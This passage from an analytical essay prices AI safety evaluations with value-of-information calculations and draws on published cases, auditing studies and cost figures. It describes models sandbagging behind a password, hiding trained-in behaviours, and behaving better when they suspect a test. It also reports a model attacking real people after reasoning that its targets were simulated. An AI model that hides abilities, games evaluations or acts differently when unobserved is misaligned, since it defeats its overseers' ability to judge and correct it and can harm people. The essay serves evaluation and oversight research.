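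The value of the information also depends on how many repairs the company can make. In one of the paper's examples, one of two components has a fault that will cost 10, each is equally likely to be the faulty one, and repairing either costs 1. A company that can make only one repair gains an expected 4 by guessing and 9 if it knows where the fault is, so the information is worth 5. A company that can make two repairs can fix both components for a gain of 8, so the information is worth only the 1 it saves by avoiding an unnecessary repair. If the company can make no repairs, the information is worth nothing.

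Findings at micro1 arrived much faster than production changes. Nine batches of interviews took place between the April change and the next one, 95 days later. A finding made at a random time between the first and last changes would have waited about six weeks on average for the next change. The smoothed rate of critical failures was 2.8% at the start of the study. It rose for roughly a month after the April change, reaching 6.3%, then fell gradually to 2.5% by August. Zhang and Esposito think the company lacked repairs more than it lacked information. They add that combining many repairs into a few releases would produce the same pattern.

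The study found no direct evidence that evaluations caused the repairs. No entry in the change record cites a finding. Of 27 groups of code changes, 63% came within a week after reviewers signed off some results, slightly below the 67% expected by chance. But this comparison is weak evidence against a link, because it detected one only 37% of the time in simulations where every change followed a finding within three weeks.

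Tests of pre-release versions provide some evidence that evaluations can give developers a useful warning. Reviewers' average rating of one version fell from 8.5 out of 10 in mid-May to 2.9 at the end of June, while engineers were changing how the agent handled lost connections. The engineers reversed one of those changes, and the decline never reached production. But the engineers' own tests, rather than the ratings, may have prompted the reversal, and the ratings had started to fall three weeks before the first of these changes. The problem appeared mainly in the reviewers' overall impressions and barely showed up in the detailed checklist. OpenAI's testers had similarly sensed a problem with GPT-4o that the formal evaluations missed.

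Even a correct finding can become outdated while it waits. Zhang and Esposito measured reliability in standard deviations of the interview scores and estimated how far it moved between evaluations. Let P be the variance of the latest estimate and q the variance that each further week adds. After s weeks, the variance is

P + qs.

For micro1, P was about 0.003 and q about 0.0074. The largest improvement around any production change was 0.20 standard deviations, or 0.04 when squared. The uncertainty, P + qs, reaches 0.04 when s is about five weeks. After that, the company could no longer tell whether the agent had changed by as much as it did around that production change.

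The five-week figure is uncertain, with a range of 1 to 21 weeks, because it rests on only 14 batches. Reliability also changed in a few jumps rather than steadily. The largest jump came in late May, seven weeks after the last production change, and the change record does not explain it. The company may have changed something outside that record, the supplier may have altered the underlying model, or different kinds of candidates may have applied. The six-week average wait for repairs is slightly longer than the estimated five weeks that a finding lasts. However, micro1 kept getting newer batches to replace the old ones, an advantage that a single evaluation before release does not have.

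More frequent evaluation would reduce the uncertainty but cost more. With some simplifying assumptions, Zhang and Esposito show that the best interval between evaluations is approximately

h* = √(2c / κq),

where c is the cost of a batch and κ is the weekly loss from each unit of variance. If the agent changes four times as fast, the best interval is half as long. They did not have the figures needed to calculate it for micro1.

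The scores improved by 0.53 standard deviations from March to August. The raw averages did not show this because a stricter reviewer, who scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than another reviewer, joined partway through. Consistent with the improvement, support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month from May to September, relative to tickets about technical problems.

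Zhang and Esposito had no unevaluated part of the service to compare against, so they cannot say how much of the improvement the evaluations caused. Instead, they ask how much of it the evaluations would have to cause to pay for themselves. Reviewers cost $7,806 a month. By September, candidates were filing 428 fewer interview tickets a month than they would have if the ratio of interview tickets to technical tickets had stayed at its May level. If handling a ticket costs $100, the evaluations break even by causing about 18% of that reduction, before counting the engineers' time. The same reasoning gave the 51% response that the running example needs to cover its cost.

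This study covers one company, whose interview agent had quality problems rather than catastrophic ones. A developer may respond faster when a finding suggests mass harm. But in Zhang and Esposito's model, the company bears the full loss from every failure, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people, which could make its developer respond less. A company can also usually repair an interview agent without withdrawing it. The study is therefore better evidence about how long routine repairs take than about whether a developer would block a release.

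### Findings that outsiders never see

The published cases probably over-represent problems that were fixed. Developers write their own system cards, and a problem they have fixed is less embarrassing to report than one they have not. Security companies have a reason to publicise flaws they helped to close, and Aurascape's account of its case is a press release. Fortune (2025) noted that Google and OpenAI had both faced criticism for late or missing model cards.

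A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that developers have fixed 90% of the findings that become public. If fixed findings are k times as likely to become public as unfixed ones, then

true odds of a fix = published odds ÷ k.

Among published findings, the odds that developers fixed the problem are 9 to 1. If k is 3, the true odds are 3 to 1 and developers fix 75% of all findings. If k is 9, they fix only half. The evaluation in the running example is worth its cost only if developers fix at least 51% of findings, which means k can be no higher than about 8.6. Nobody knows k, because estimating it would require a count of the unpublished findings.

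Secrecy can also hide strong responses. If a developer abandons a model after a bad test, it may publish no system card or other record of the hold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has separate sections on unreleased models and on redactions, so some relevant decisions probably remain confidential. Serious incidents that affect outsiders, as at Hugging Face, are harder to hide and may be over-represented. The direction of the bias in the public record is therefore clearer for patches, because successful ones are good publicity, than for holds.

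Even a published decision may show only how a developer responded to one particular result. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's higher threshold for biological risk, but objects that the company had not made clear what score would have crossed it. If a developer releases a model that scored 3, for example, an outsider cannot tell whether a score of 5 would have stopped the release or led the developer to raise the threshold.

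### Response rates and lags

The record supports different assumptions for different kinds of response, so an analyst should not combine the cases into one average.

| Type of finding | Response in the published cases | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw with a ready patch | Nearly always fixed | One business day to two weeks after launch |
| Dangerous ability | One complete hold on general release, then safeguards | Before launch |
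| Unwanted behaviour found before launch | Release in all four cases, with some or possible changes in two | Changes made by launch, where there were any |
| Unwanted behaviour found after launch | Complete withdrawal, or misuse reduced by 94–98% in a new model | Two days to 15 weeks |
| Routine quality problem | Three production changes after 14 batches of evaluations | About six weeks, if the changes responded to findings |

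An analyst can reasonably start by assuming that developers will act on at least 90% of findings that need only an easy patch, then lower that figure to account for unpublished failures. The evidence that developers will restrict a release is much weaker. The table of cases contains six findings that developers had before launch, counting the safeguard flaws in ChatGPT agent as one. Two led to clear restrictions or repairs. GPT-6.2 received a partial repair, the effect of Apollo's advice on Opus 4 is unclear, and the other two releases went ahead without a hold.

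The response rate is between two and four out of six, or 33% to 67%, depending on how the analyst counts the two doubtful cases. Even if the six were a random sample, the 95% confidence intervals for those two rates would together run from about 4% to 96%. All six come from two companies, and Anthropic changed its promises about pausing partway through the period. The running example needs a response rate of 51%, which is near the middle of both ranges, so we cannot tell from past cases whether the evaluation is worth its cost of 20.

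The lags are less of an obstacle. If harm is spread evenly over a year, a complete withdrawal after two days preserves almost all of the evaluation's value of 39. A response that takes 15 weeks and then removes 96% of the problem, along with a proportional share of the benefits, still leaves about 27, which is above the price. With no response, the value is zero. Unless much of the harm comes early, an institute should therefore worry more about whether the developer will act than about whether it takes two days or 15 weeks.

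## How much a result reveals and how much is at stake

The break-even response rate of 51% holds only under the running example's assumptions: a prior of 10%, flags for 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, and a loss of 600 from a dangerous release. For a real evaluation, somebody has to estimate all of these. Write π for the prior, s and f for the shares of dangerous and safe models that the evaluation flags, L for the loss from a dangerous release and G for the gain from a safe one. If the developer would deploy without the evaluation, and responds to it fully, then

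value = π × s × L − (1 − π) × f × G.

In the example, that is 48 of harm prevented minus 9 of benefit given up. The first term multiplies π, s and L, the three inputs that are hardest to supply for AI, so an error in any of them changes the harm prevented in the same proportion. Cutting the detection rate s from 80% to 40% cuts EVSI from 39 to 15, which is less than the evaluation's cost of 20. The break-even detection rate is about 48%.

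### Tests on models with known faults

Researchers can measure s and f by training faults into some models, leaving others sound, and asking testers to tell them apart. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's pre-release methods this way. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two benign ones. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

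In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), testers had the harder problem of working out which of five models were sandbagging, or concealing an ability during a test. One team had trained two of the models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, and had given the three benign models harmless oddities, such as switching languages, to confuse the testers. After up to 160 hours, the testers had caught one sandbagging model, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three benign models. After a further 80 hours, in which they were allowed to train the models, they were still wrong about three of the five.

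These samples are too small to estimate a detection rate from, as Taylor and colleagues say of their own. For one success in two runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 99%. Even three successes in three runs are compatible with a true rate of 29%.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour in a larger set of 56 models and trained the models not to confess. An auditing agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The table shows some of the agent's success rates and, for each, what the evaluation in the running example would be worth if it detected dangerous models at that rate and still flagged 10% of safe ones.

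| Agent's tools | Hidden behaviour | Success rate | EVSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | All 14 | 35.5% | 12.3 |
| Best tool | All 14 | 58.0% | 25.8 |
| Best tool | All 14, in the easiest group of models to audit | 86.6% | 43.0 |
| Chat only | Concern for animal welfare | 94% | 47.3 |
| Chat only | Deferring to users | 27% | 6.9 |

The same agent with the same tools was therefore an excellent evaluator or a nearly worthless one, depending on what was wrong with the model. The scoring was also lenient, because the agent submitted ten guesses about each model and a run succeeded if any of them was right. An agent that has to name ten suspicions will also name ten about a sound model, so these success rates cannot serve as s without a matching measurement of f.

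### Hidden abilities, narrow tests and small samples

Even an honest model may fail to show an ability if the tester uses poor prompts, too few tools or too little time. Evaluators call this under-elicitation. Taylor and colleagues found that training a model on a single correct answer to a test question was a promising remedy for sandbagging. It brought out the sandbaggers' full performance every time. It sometimes improved benign models too, so it couldn't reliably identify sandbaggers, but that doesn't matter to an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do.

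Repeating a test helps when a model succeeds only some of the time. A new version of Claude Mythos succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no earlier model had completed, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. If the true success rate is 30%, a single attempt would miss the ability 70% of the time, and ten attempts would miss it 3% of the time. But 3 successes in 10 are also compatible with a true rate of about 7%, and at that rate ten attempts would miss the ability about half the time.

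A test can also look for the wrong dangers. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that fixed sets of questions cannot capture harms that develop over a long exchange between a person and a model. Suppose the evaluation in the running example covers only half of the ways a model could be dangerous, and flags models that are dangerous in other ways no more often than safe models. Its overall detection rate is then 45% and its value is 18, so it no longer covers its cost. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful ability or behaviour, and that the worst behaviour a tester finds is only a lower bound on the worst possible. It cites a competition whose entrants found over 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems.

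Rare behaviour is the hardest to test for. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a benchmark of 520 prompts. Suppose a dangerous model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable model to one in 2,000. A result with no harmful answers then multiplies the odds of danger by 0.77, which in the running example lowers the probability from 10% to 7.9%. Exactly one harmful answer multiplies the odds by 1.54 and raises the probability to 14.6%, barely enough to justify a hold. An evaluation that flagged any model with at least one harmful answer would be worth only 3.7.

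If both kinds of model misbehaved ten times as often, the same 520 prompts would be worth about 25, provided that the evaluator moved the threshold for a flag to five harmful answers. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. They can say a good deal about common harms and very little about rare ones. When a dangerous model misbehaves at rate p and an acceptable one at half that rate, the number of prompts needed for a clean result to cut the odds of danger tenfold is approximately

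n = 4.6 / p.

That is about 460 prompts for a rate of one in 100, and 460,000 for a rate of one in 100,000. A method that better separates dangerous models from acceptable ones can provide the same evidence with far fewer trials. In Kaur's illustration, one attempt by a method that elicits harmful behavior from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones provides as much evidence as roughly 4,400 prompts at the one-in-1,000 rate. An attack that succeeds against 90% of both groups provides no evidence, so a high success rate alone doesn't show that a test is informative.

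These formulas treat the prompts as independent trials. If a model recognises the benchmark and behaves carefully throughout, thousands of prompts may reveal little more than a single prompt would.

### Models that suspect a test

The AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The finding accompanied the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) describes it. The figure measures how often the model considered this possibility, but the size of the error in the test result also depends on how much doing so changed the model's behaviour.

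Let a be the share of test runs in which a dangerous model suspects a test, and e the share of its bad behaviour that suspicion removes. If the chance of a flag falls in the same proportion, the evaluation's detection rate becomes

s = 0.8 × (1 − a × e).

Two groups of experiments give values for *e*. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes work with OpenAI in which researchers edited o3's written reasoning. When they removed thoughts about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such thoughts, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice took a task that offered an easy chance to cheat and added one sentence telling the model that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to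 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed. The table applies each reduction to the running example, with *a* set at 96%.

| Change in bad behaviour | Reduction, e | Detection rate | EVSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 80% | 39 |
| Fable 5.1: 57% to 53% | 7% | 75% | 36 |
| o3, thoughts inserted: 24.5% to 18.6% | 24% | 62% | 28 |
| o3, thoughts removed: 24.2% to 13.2% | 45% | 45% | 18 |
| Fable 5.2: 34% to 7% | 79% | 19% | 2 |
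| Bad behaviour disappears | 100% | 3% | 0 |

With the same 96% rate of suspicion, the evaluation could be worth anything from 0 to 39. It covers its cost if suspicion removes less than about 41% of the bad behaviour, and some measurements are above that threshold while others are below it. None of the measurements comes from Mythos 5.2, and peralice calls the Fable results very tentative.

The chance of a flag may not fall in proportion to the behaviour either. An evaluator who flags any model that acts covertly in more than 10% of runs would flag o3 at both 24.2% and 13.2%, so its suspicion would not change the result. With a 20% cut-off, its suspicion would turn a flag into a pass.

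Suspicion that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. In the AI Security Institute's July incident, Mythos 5 attacked real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks the situation is simulated, though a developer might dismiss such a result as a false alarm because the model thought nobody would get hurt.

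The purpose a model attributes to a test also seems to affect its behavior. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) gave harmful requests to the open model Qwen3-32B. It refused 35% of the time when it did not mention a test, 43% when it identified the request as a test of its abilities, and 80% when it identified the request as a test of its safety. Some of the gap could come from differences between the requests. They also inserted each kind of thought directly, but the paper contradicts itself about the direction of the effect, so the experiment doesn't settle whether these thoughts cause the gap.

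A model that is good at recognising tests does not necessarily behave differently in them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test and real transcripts. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared different measures of test awareness and its effects across 37 open models, and only one of 15 correlations was statistically significant. Telling models that a grader would assess their answers lowered average compliance with harmful requests from 18% to 13%, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it to 12%.

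An evaluator cannot rely on counting the remarks in a model's written reasoning that show it suspects a test, because models don't write down everything. Apollo Research notes that Anthropic found internal signs of unspoken suspicion in Mythos Preview in 6.5% of cases, and stated suspicion in 0.8%. Using such internal signs, Anthropic's reviewers judged that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. An analyst needs to know whether awareness made those choices better or worse, and by how much, but cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave almost no indication of either. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because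 of training or because they recognise the test.

Overestimating the detection rate can cause losses beyond the evaluation's fee. Suppose the prior probability that a model is dangerous is 30%, high enough that the developer would hold the model without an evaluation. If the evaluation catches 80% of dangerous models, a pass justifies release and the evaluation is worth 27. If it catches only 40% but the developer still trusts a pass, the developer releases models that have a 22% chance of being dangerous, and the evaluation's value is −45.

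### The probability of danger before the test

At its original detection rate, the evaluation is worth its cost of 20 for any prior between about 6% and 33%. This range is fairly wide, but the evidence on AI models does not reliably show that the prior falls within it.

The record of earlier models provides a starting estimate of the probability that the next model is dangerous. If we start by treating every possible rate of danger as equally likely, and n comparable models have all turned out to be safe, that probability is 1/(n + 2). The Jeffreys prior, another standard starting assumption, gives 0.5/(n + 1).

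| Earlier models, all safe | Equal weights: prior | EVSI | Jeffreys: prior | EVSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3% | 30.8 | 4.5% | 12.3 |
| 40 | 2.4% | 1.7 | 1.2% | 0 |

After ten safe models, whether the evaluation is worth buying still depends on which of two textbook assumptions is used, but after 40 it is not worth buying under either. Forty comparable models are hard to find, though, because each new model can do things that its predecessors could not. A long safe record among models that could not plan a serious attack is weak evidence about the first one that can. The record also leaves out models that developers withheld, which never had the chance to do harm in general use.

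Near misses are more common than disasters, but it is hard to turn them into a rate. In Anthropic's search for unauthorised access, a first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. The wider search found four incidents in 481 million transcripts, or one in 120 million. The AI Security Institute's figure for Mythos 5 is nine runs in 43, or about one in five. These rates differ mainly because their denominators count different things. In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model had no opportunity to attack anybody, whereas the institute had asked Mythos 5 to hack a simulated network, and the safeguards that Anthropic uses for general release were switched off. None of the three rates is the probability that a model is dangerous once released with its safeguards on.

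The remaining option is to ask experts. Raiffa's engineers and marketing specialists were overconfident about their own products, even though they could check their forecasts against sales. Somebody estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe gets almost no such feedback. An analyst can at least test the experts on related questions that will be settled within weeks, such as whether outsiders will break a new safeguard within a month of release, and give more weight to the experts who forecast well.

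Experts will still disagree, and the order of the calculation then matters. Suppose one expert gives a probability of 1% and another 20%, and the developer trusts them equally. Averaging the probabilities first gives a prior of 10.5% and an EVSI of about 41. Calculating EVSI for each expert first gives 0 and 48, which average 24. The lower figure is wrong for this developer because it assumes the developer will learn which expert is right before deciding what to do without the evaluation.

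### Why higher stakes can make a test worthless

A test's EVSI rises at first as the possible loss grows, then falls. The table keeps the prior, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate at their original values. The last two columns are for a developer that deploys by default whatever the stakes. They show what this developer would gain by holding back only flagged models, and by holding back every model without testing any.

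| Loss from a dangerous release | Best option without a test | EVSI | Default deployer: hold after a flag | Default deployer: hold everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Deploy | 0 | −1 | −80 |
| 112.5 | Deploy | 0 | 0 | −78.75 |
| 600 | Deploy | 39 | 39 | −30 |
| 900 | Either | 63 | 63 | 0 |
| 2,000 | Hold | 41 | 151 | 110 |
| 4,050 | Hold | 0 | 315 | 315 |
| 10,000 | Hold | 0 | 791 | 910 |

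When the loss L is below 112.5, even a flagged model is worth releasing, so the result does not change the decision. Between 112.5 and 900, the evaluation prevents harm, and EVSI is 0.08L − 9. EVSI peaks at 63 when the loss is 900, where a developer without a test would have no preference between deploying and holding. Above 900, the best option without a test is to hold, so the evaluation helps by allowing safe models to be released. EVSI is then 81 − 0.02L, where 0.02 is the probability that a model is dangerous and passes. As the loss grows, these missed models offset more of the benefit, and above 4,050 even a pass does not justify release.

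For the developer that deploys by default, the value is 0.08L − 9 at every level of the loss, so it grows without limit as the loss grows. People who argue that catastrophic risks make evaluations enormously valuable probably have this case in mind. Above a loss of 900, however, part of the value comes from correcting a bad default. At 2,000, the evaluation is worth 151 to this developer, but persuading it to hold without any test would achieve 110 of that. At 10,000, holding everything is better than following the test's results.

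EVSI peaks because only the loss changes while the gain from a safe release stays fixed. If the gain grew in the same proportion, EVSI would grow with both. The ratio of loss to gain therefore determines which part of the curve applies. The gain is smaller for a developer whose model offers little that rival models don't already provide. If the gain in the running example were 50 instead of 100, the best option without a test would be to hold, and EVSI would fall from 39 to 28.5.

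Where the possible loss is very large, the evaluation has value only if it misses very few dangerous models. A pass justifies release only if the detection rate is above 91.9% for a loss of 10,000, or above 99.2% for a loss of 100,000. Nobody could establish such rates from five models, or from 56. A better test would restore the value, to at most 90, but its buyer would need strong evidence that it was better.

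### Putting a figure on the loss

To place a real model on this curve, an analyst has to express harm and benefit in the same unit. Suppose each unit in the running example is worth £1m. At the £30,000 per healthy year of life that Fenwick and colleagues used, a death that takes away forty healthy years counts as £1.2m. The loss of 600 then corresponds to 500 deaths, and EVSI reaches zero at 3,375 deaths. If a healthy year were valued at ten times as much, the figures would be 50 and about 338. The value placed on a life therefore affects both whether the developer should deploy by default and whether the test is worth anything.

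The loss should include only the harm that the release adds. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes measuring what malicious tasks a person and a model can accomplish together, which comes closer to measuring added harm than testing the model's outputs alone. An analyst would then multiply the number of people likely to attempt an attack by the increase in their chance of success and by the damage from each success. If each estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of three, a central estimate of 600 could mean a true value anywhere from 22 to 16,200, and EVSI is zero at both ends of that range.

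The evaluation can still be valuable when the loss is uncertain. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a dangerous release would cause a loss of 100 and a 10% chance that it would cause a loss of 5,100. If the developer knew which figure was correct, EVSI would be zero in either case. But the developer does not know, so it has to use the average loss of 600, at which the evaluation is worth 39.

In this case, research into how much harm the model could do might be a better investment than the evaluation. If the developer learned the true loss, it would deploy when the loss was 100 and hold when it was 5,100, for an expected net benefit of 72. That is 42 more than deploying on present evidence, compared with 39 more from the evaluation. Doing both would add only 3 to the value of the evaluation alone. The rare, severe case accounts for 510 of the average loss of 600, so an analyst who used the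 most likely loss instead of the average would value the evaluation at zero.

### When people dispute the numbers

Instead of defending one set of estimates, an analyst can work out how far each could move before the decision changed. With the other inputs at their original values, the evaluation in the running example is worth its cost if

- the detection rate is at least 48%;
- the false-alarm rate is at most 31%;
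- the prior is between 6% and 33%;
- the loss is between about 363 and 3,050.

Two parties may then agree on whether to buy the evaluation while disagreeing about how likely and how harmful the danger is. Someone who thinks that danger is ten times less likely but ten times more harmful, with a prior of 1% and a loss of 6,000, would value the evaluation at 38 instead of 39. Such ranges are weak because each allows for an error in only one estimate. A detection rate of 60% or a prior of 7% is acceptable on its own, but together they reduce the value to about 16.

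If the parties cannot agree on a prior, they could use a rule that needs only a range for it. Under *maximin*, they choose the option whose worst expected result is best. Under *minimax regret*, they choose the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best available choice. The table applies both rules to three options: deploying without a test, holding without a test, and paying 20 for the evaluation and following its result.

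| Range for the prior | Maximin | Minimax regret | Largest shortfall under minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 30% | Test | Test | 25 |
| 1% to 50% | Hold | Test | 35 |
| 0% to 100% | Hold | Hold | 100 |

People who favour these rules argue that a single probability is falsely precise, and that a regulator should not impose one expert's guess on everybody who would bear the harm. For the first range, their case is strong because both rules recommend the test without anyone having to choose a number inside it. Bayesians can reply that the dispute is now about where the range ends, which someone still has to decide. Extending the upper end from 30% to 50% reverses the maximin choice, even if everyone thinks 50% very unlikely.

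A written safety case lets people examine the judgement without settling on a number. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that decision-makers record why they consider a system safe to deploy, what they do not understand about it, and whether that matters. Such a record would show whether a developer had relied on a pass without knowing the test's detection rate. It would not be enough to decide whether an institute should spend 20 on the evaluation, because anyone making that choice has to weigh the price against the benefit, and so implicitly puts a value on the harm.

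## Pricing an evaluation with every adjustment included

An institute deciding whether to spend 20 on the evaluation in the running example can combine all the earlier corrections in one calculation. It has eight steps:

1. Name the decision, the person or company that makes it, and the options. In the example, the developer chooses how much of its planned deployment to carry out in each of 12 months.
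2. Set the baseline. Without the evaluation, this developer would deploy in full.
3. Choose a prior. The model is dangerous with probability 10%.
4. Estimate the likelihood of each result. The evaluation flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones.
5. Forecast the response to each result, month by month. Here a pass changes nothing, and a flag leads to the slow, partial response that holds back 37.5% of the deployment on average.
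6. Value the outcomes. A dangerous release loses 600 and a safe one gains 100, both evenly over the year.
7. Add up the cost, including any benefit lost while waiting for the result and any harm that the test itself might do. The total is 20.
8. Vary the inputs to see which of them could reverse the decision.

It's best to write down the forecast in the fifth step before calculating anything, because an analyst who already knows the total may be tempted to adjust the forecast.

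Ordinary value-of-information calculations, such as the general form in *The Last Expectation* (2026), assume that the decision-maker chooses the action with the lowest expected cost after each result. An institute that does not control the release has to use its forecast of the developer's response instead. If the developer holds every flagged model, the evaluation is worth 39, or 19 after its cost, and the institute should buy it. Under the forecast response, the evaluation is worth only 14.6, which is 5.4 less than it costs, so the institute should refuse it. The evaluation breaks even at the average response of 51% calculated earlier.

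### What evaluations cost

Published costs range from about a thousand dollars to several million. *Risky-Bench* (2026) tested the safety of seven AI agents on about 1,000 tasks each and estimates the fees for using the models at $1,500, though its token counts and prices work out to about $2,400. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that 21,730 runs by nine models on nine benchmarks cost about $40,000. Doing each run eight times to measure the agents' reliability would raise that to about $320,000. Those benchmarks measure general abilities, but tests of dangerous abilities often need similarly long runs.

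Many tests also need a human baseline, which shows how well people do the same tasks. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biological abilities, paid qualified biologists $200 for each task they finished, with a five-hour limit on each. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement about AI experiments, recruited 24 experts and paid each for 4 to 16 hours of reading before the task, so preparation alone took between 96 and 384 paid hours.

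Trials with human participants are among the most expensive evaluations. In 2025 the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks of laboratory tasks related to building a virus, and let a randomly chosen group use AI models. The trial's paper, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), says participants received hourly pay and a bonus for finishing. METR (2026) puts the total cost at $1.9m, or about $12,400 per participant, and says the project occupied four people for over a year. It compares this cost with those of two biology benchmarks, VCT at an estimated $0.4m and LAB-Bench at $2.9m. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gives a lower range of tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars for benchmarks, and adds that running a finished benchmark on a new model costs a fraction of that.

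Some materials are expensive too. One evaluation company told Axios that a harder hacking test would require unpublished software flaws, which can sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

Institute budgets are larger, but they cover more than individual tests. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, DSIT (2025), planned £66m for the AI Security Institute in 2025/26, then £60m a year until 2029/30. DSIT's later annual report says the institute has over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 models. Dividing the budget by the number of models would overstate the price of a test, because the institute also does research and builds software that other evaluators use. In the United States, Congress gave CAISI up to $10m for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House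 Science* (2026).

Whether such prices are high depends on the stakes. If each unit in the running example is worth $1m, a dangerous release causes a $600m loss and a test at Active Site's price costs 1.9 units. If that test were as accurate as the evaluation in the example, it would break even if the developer held back 5% of flagged deployment. If each unit is worth $100,000, the same test costs 19 units, and the developer would have to hold back 49% for it to break even.

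Delay may also cost more than the fee. In the earlier example, with a fixed retirement date and a full hold after a flag, each month of waiting for a result lost 5.75 units. At $1m a unit, that is $5.75m a month, or three times the budget of the Active Site trial. METR says that companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. Four new leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running.

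### Earlier attempts to value AI evaluations

No published study appears to have calculated an EVSI or ENBS for an AI safety evaluation, or compared the costs and benefits of one, although the search was limited and may have missed one. Some work supplies parts of the calculation.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, present their model as a way of thinking about the value of information from tests. They place dangerous abilities on a scale from 0 to 10 and assume that evaluators judge a model by the highest level that any test detects. If tests detect danger at a constant rate k per unit of the scale, the chance that they miss a model at level y that has crossed a threshold y* is

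e^(−k(y − y*)).

In one scenario from Bova and colleagues, the threshold is level 5 and evaluators test properly only up to level 6. If the detection rate is high, they have about a 10% chance of never noticing that a model has crossed the threshold. At a quarter of that rate, the chance is about 40%. In the running example, a 90% chance of detection would make the evaluation worth 45 with a full response or 17 with the weaker one, and a 60% chance would make it worth 27 or 10. But Bova and colleagues leave out harms and false alarms, so their model can be used to estimate the chance of detection but not the evaluation's value. They do name "motivated reasoning" as a barrier, since a developer under a deadline may dismiss early warnings as false positives and then work to justify doing so.

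*The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) proposes that an organisation should act only when its confidence that a decision is warranted exceeds a threshold set in advance. The paper describes the confidence score as conceptual and does not price the evidence needed to raise it. An organisation below the threshold can gather more evidence, defer the decision or add other controls, but it cannot use the rule to work out which is worth the money. The rule would favour a test that moved confidence past the threshold just as much if the test cost 2,000 as if it cost 20.

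The nearest thing to a preposterior analysis comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and biology experts before the Active Site results came out. The respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. They also estimated how that chance would change depending on the results of a repeat trial with newer models. If 25% of novices with AI succeeded, against 5% without it, their median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%.

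These are posteriors for results that do not exist yet, as the second step of preposterior analysis requires. The survey did not include decisions, payoffs or a study cost. Suppose, for illustration, that the outbreak would cost $1 trillion and that a $500m safeguard would remove a tenth of the risk. At a risk of 0.3%, the safeguard prevents an expected loss of $300m, so it is not worth adopting. At 0.7%, it prevents $700m and is worth adopting, for a net gain of $200m. If the repeat trial has a 5% chance of finding the fivefold effect and otherwise leaves the risk at 0.3%, its EVSI is $10m. With a response of 37.5%, it is worth $3.75m, still about twice what the original trial cost.

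That conclusion is fragile. The forecasters' median prediction was that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in the 2026 repeat, so a 5% chance of the fivefold effect may be too high. With the weaker response, the trial is worth running only if that chance is at least 2.5%. The cost of the safeguard matters even more. The trial would be worth nothing to this decision if the safeguard cost less than $300m, because the safeguard would be worth adopting without the trial, or more than $700m, because it would not be worth adopting even after the fivefold result.

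### Better tests or better responses

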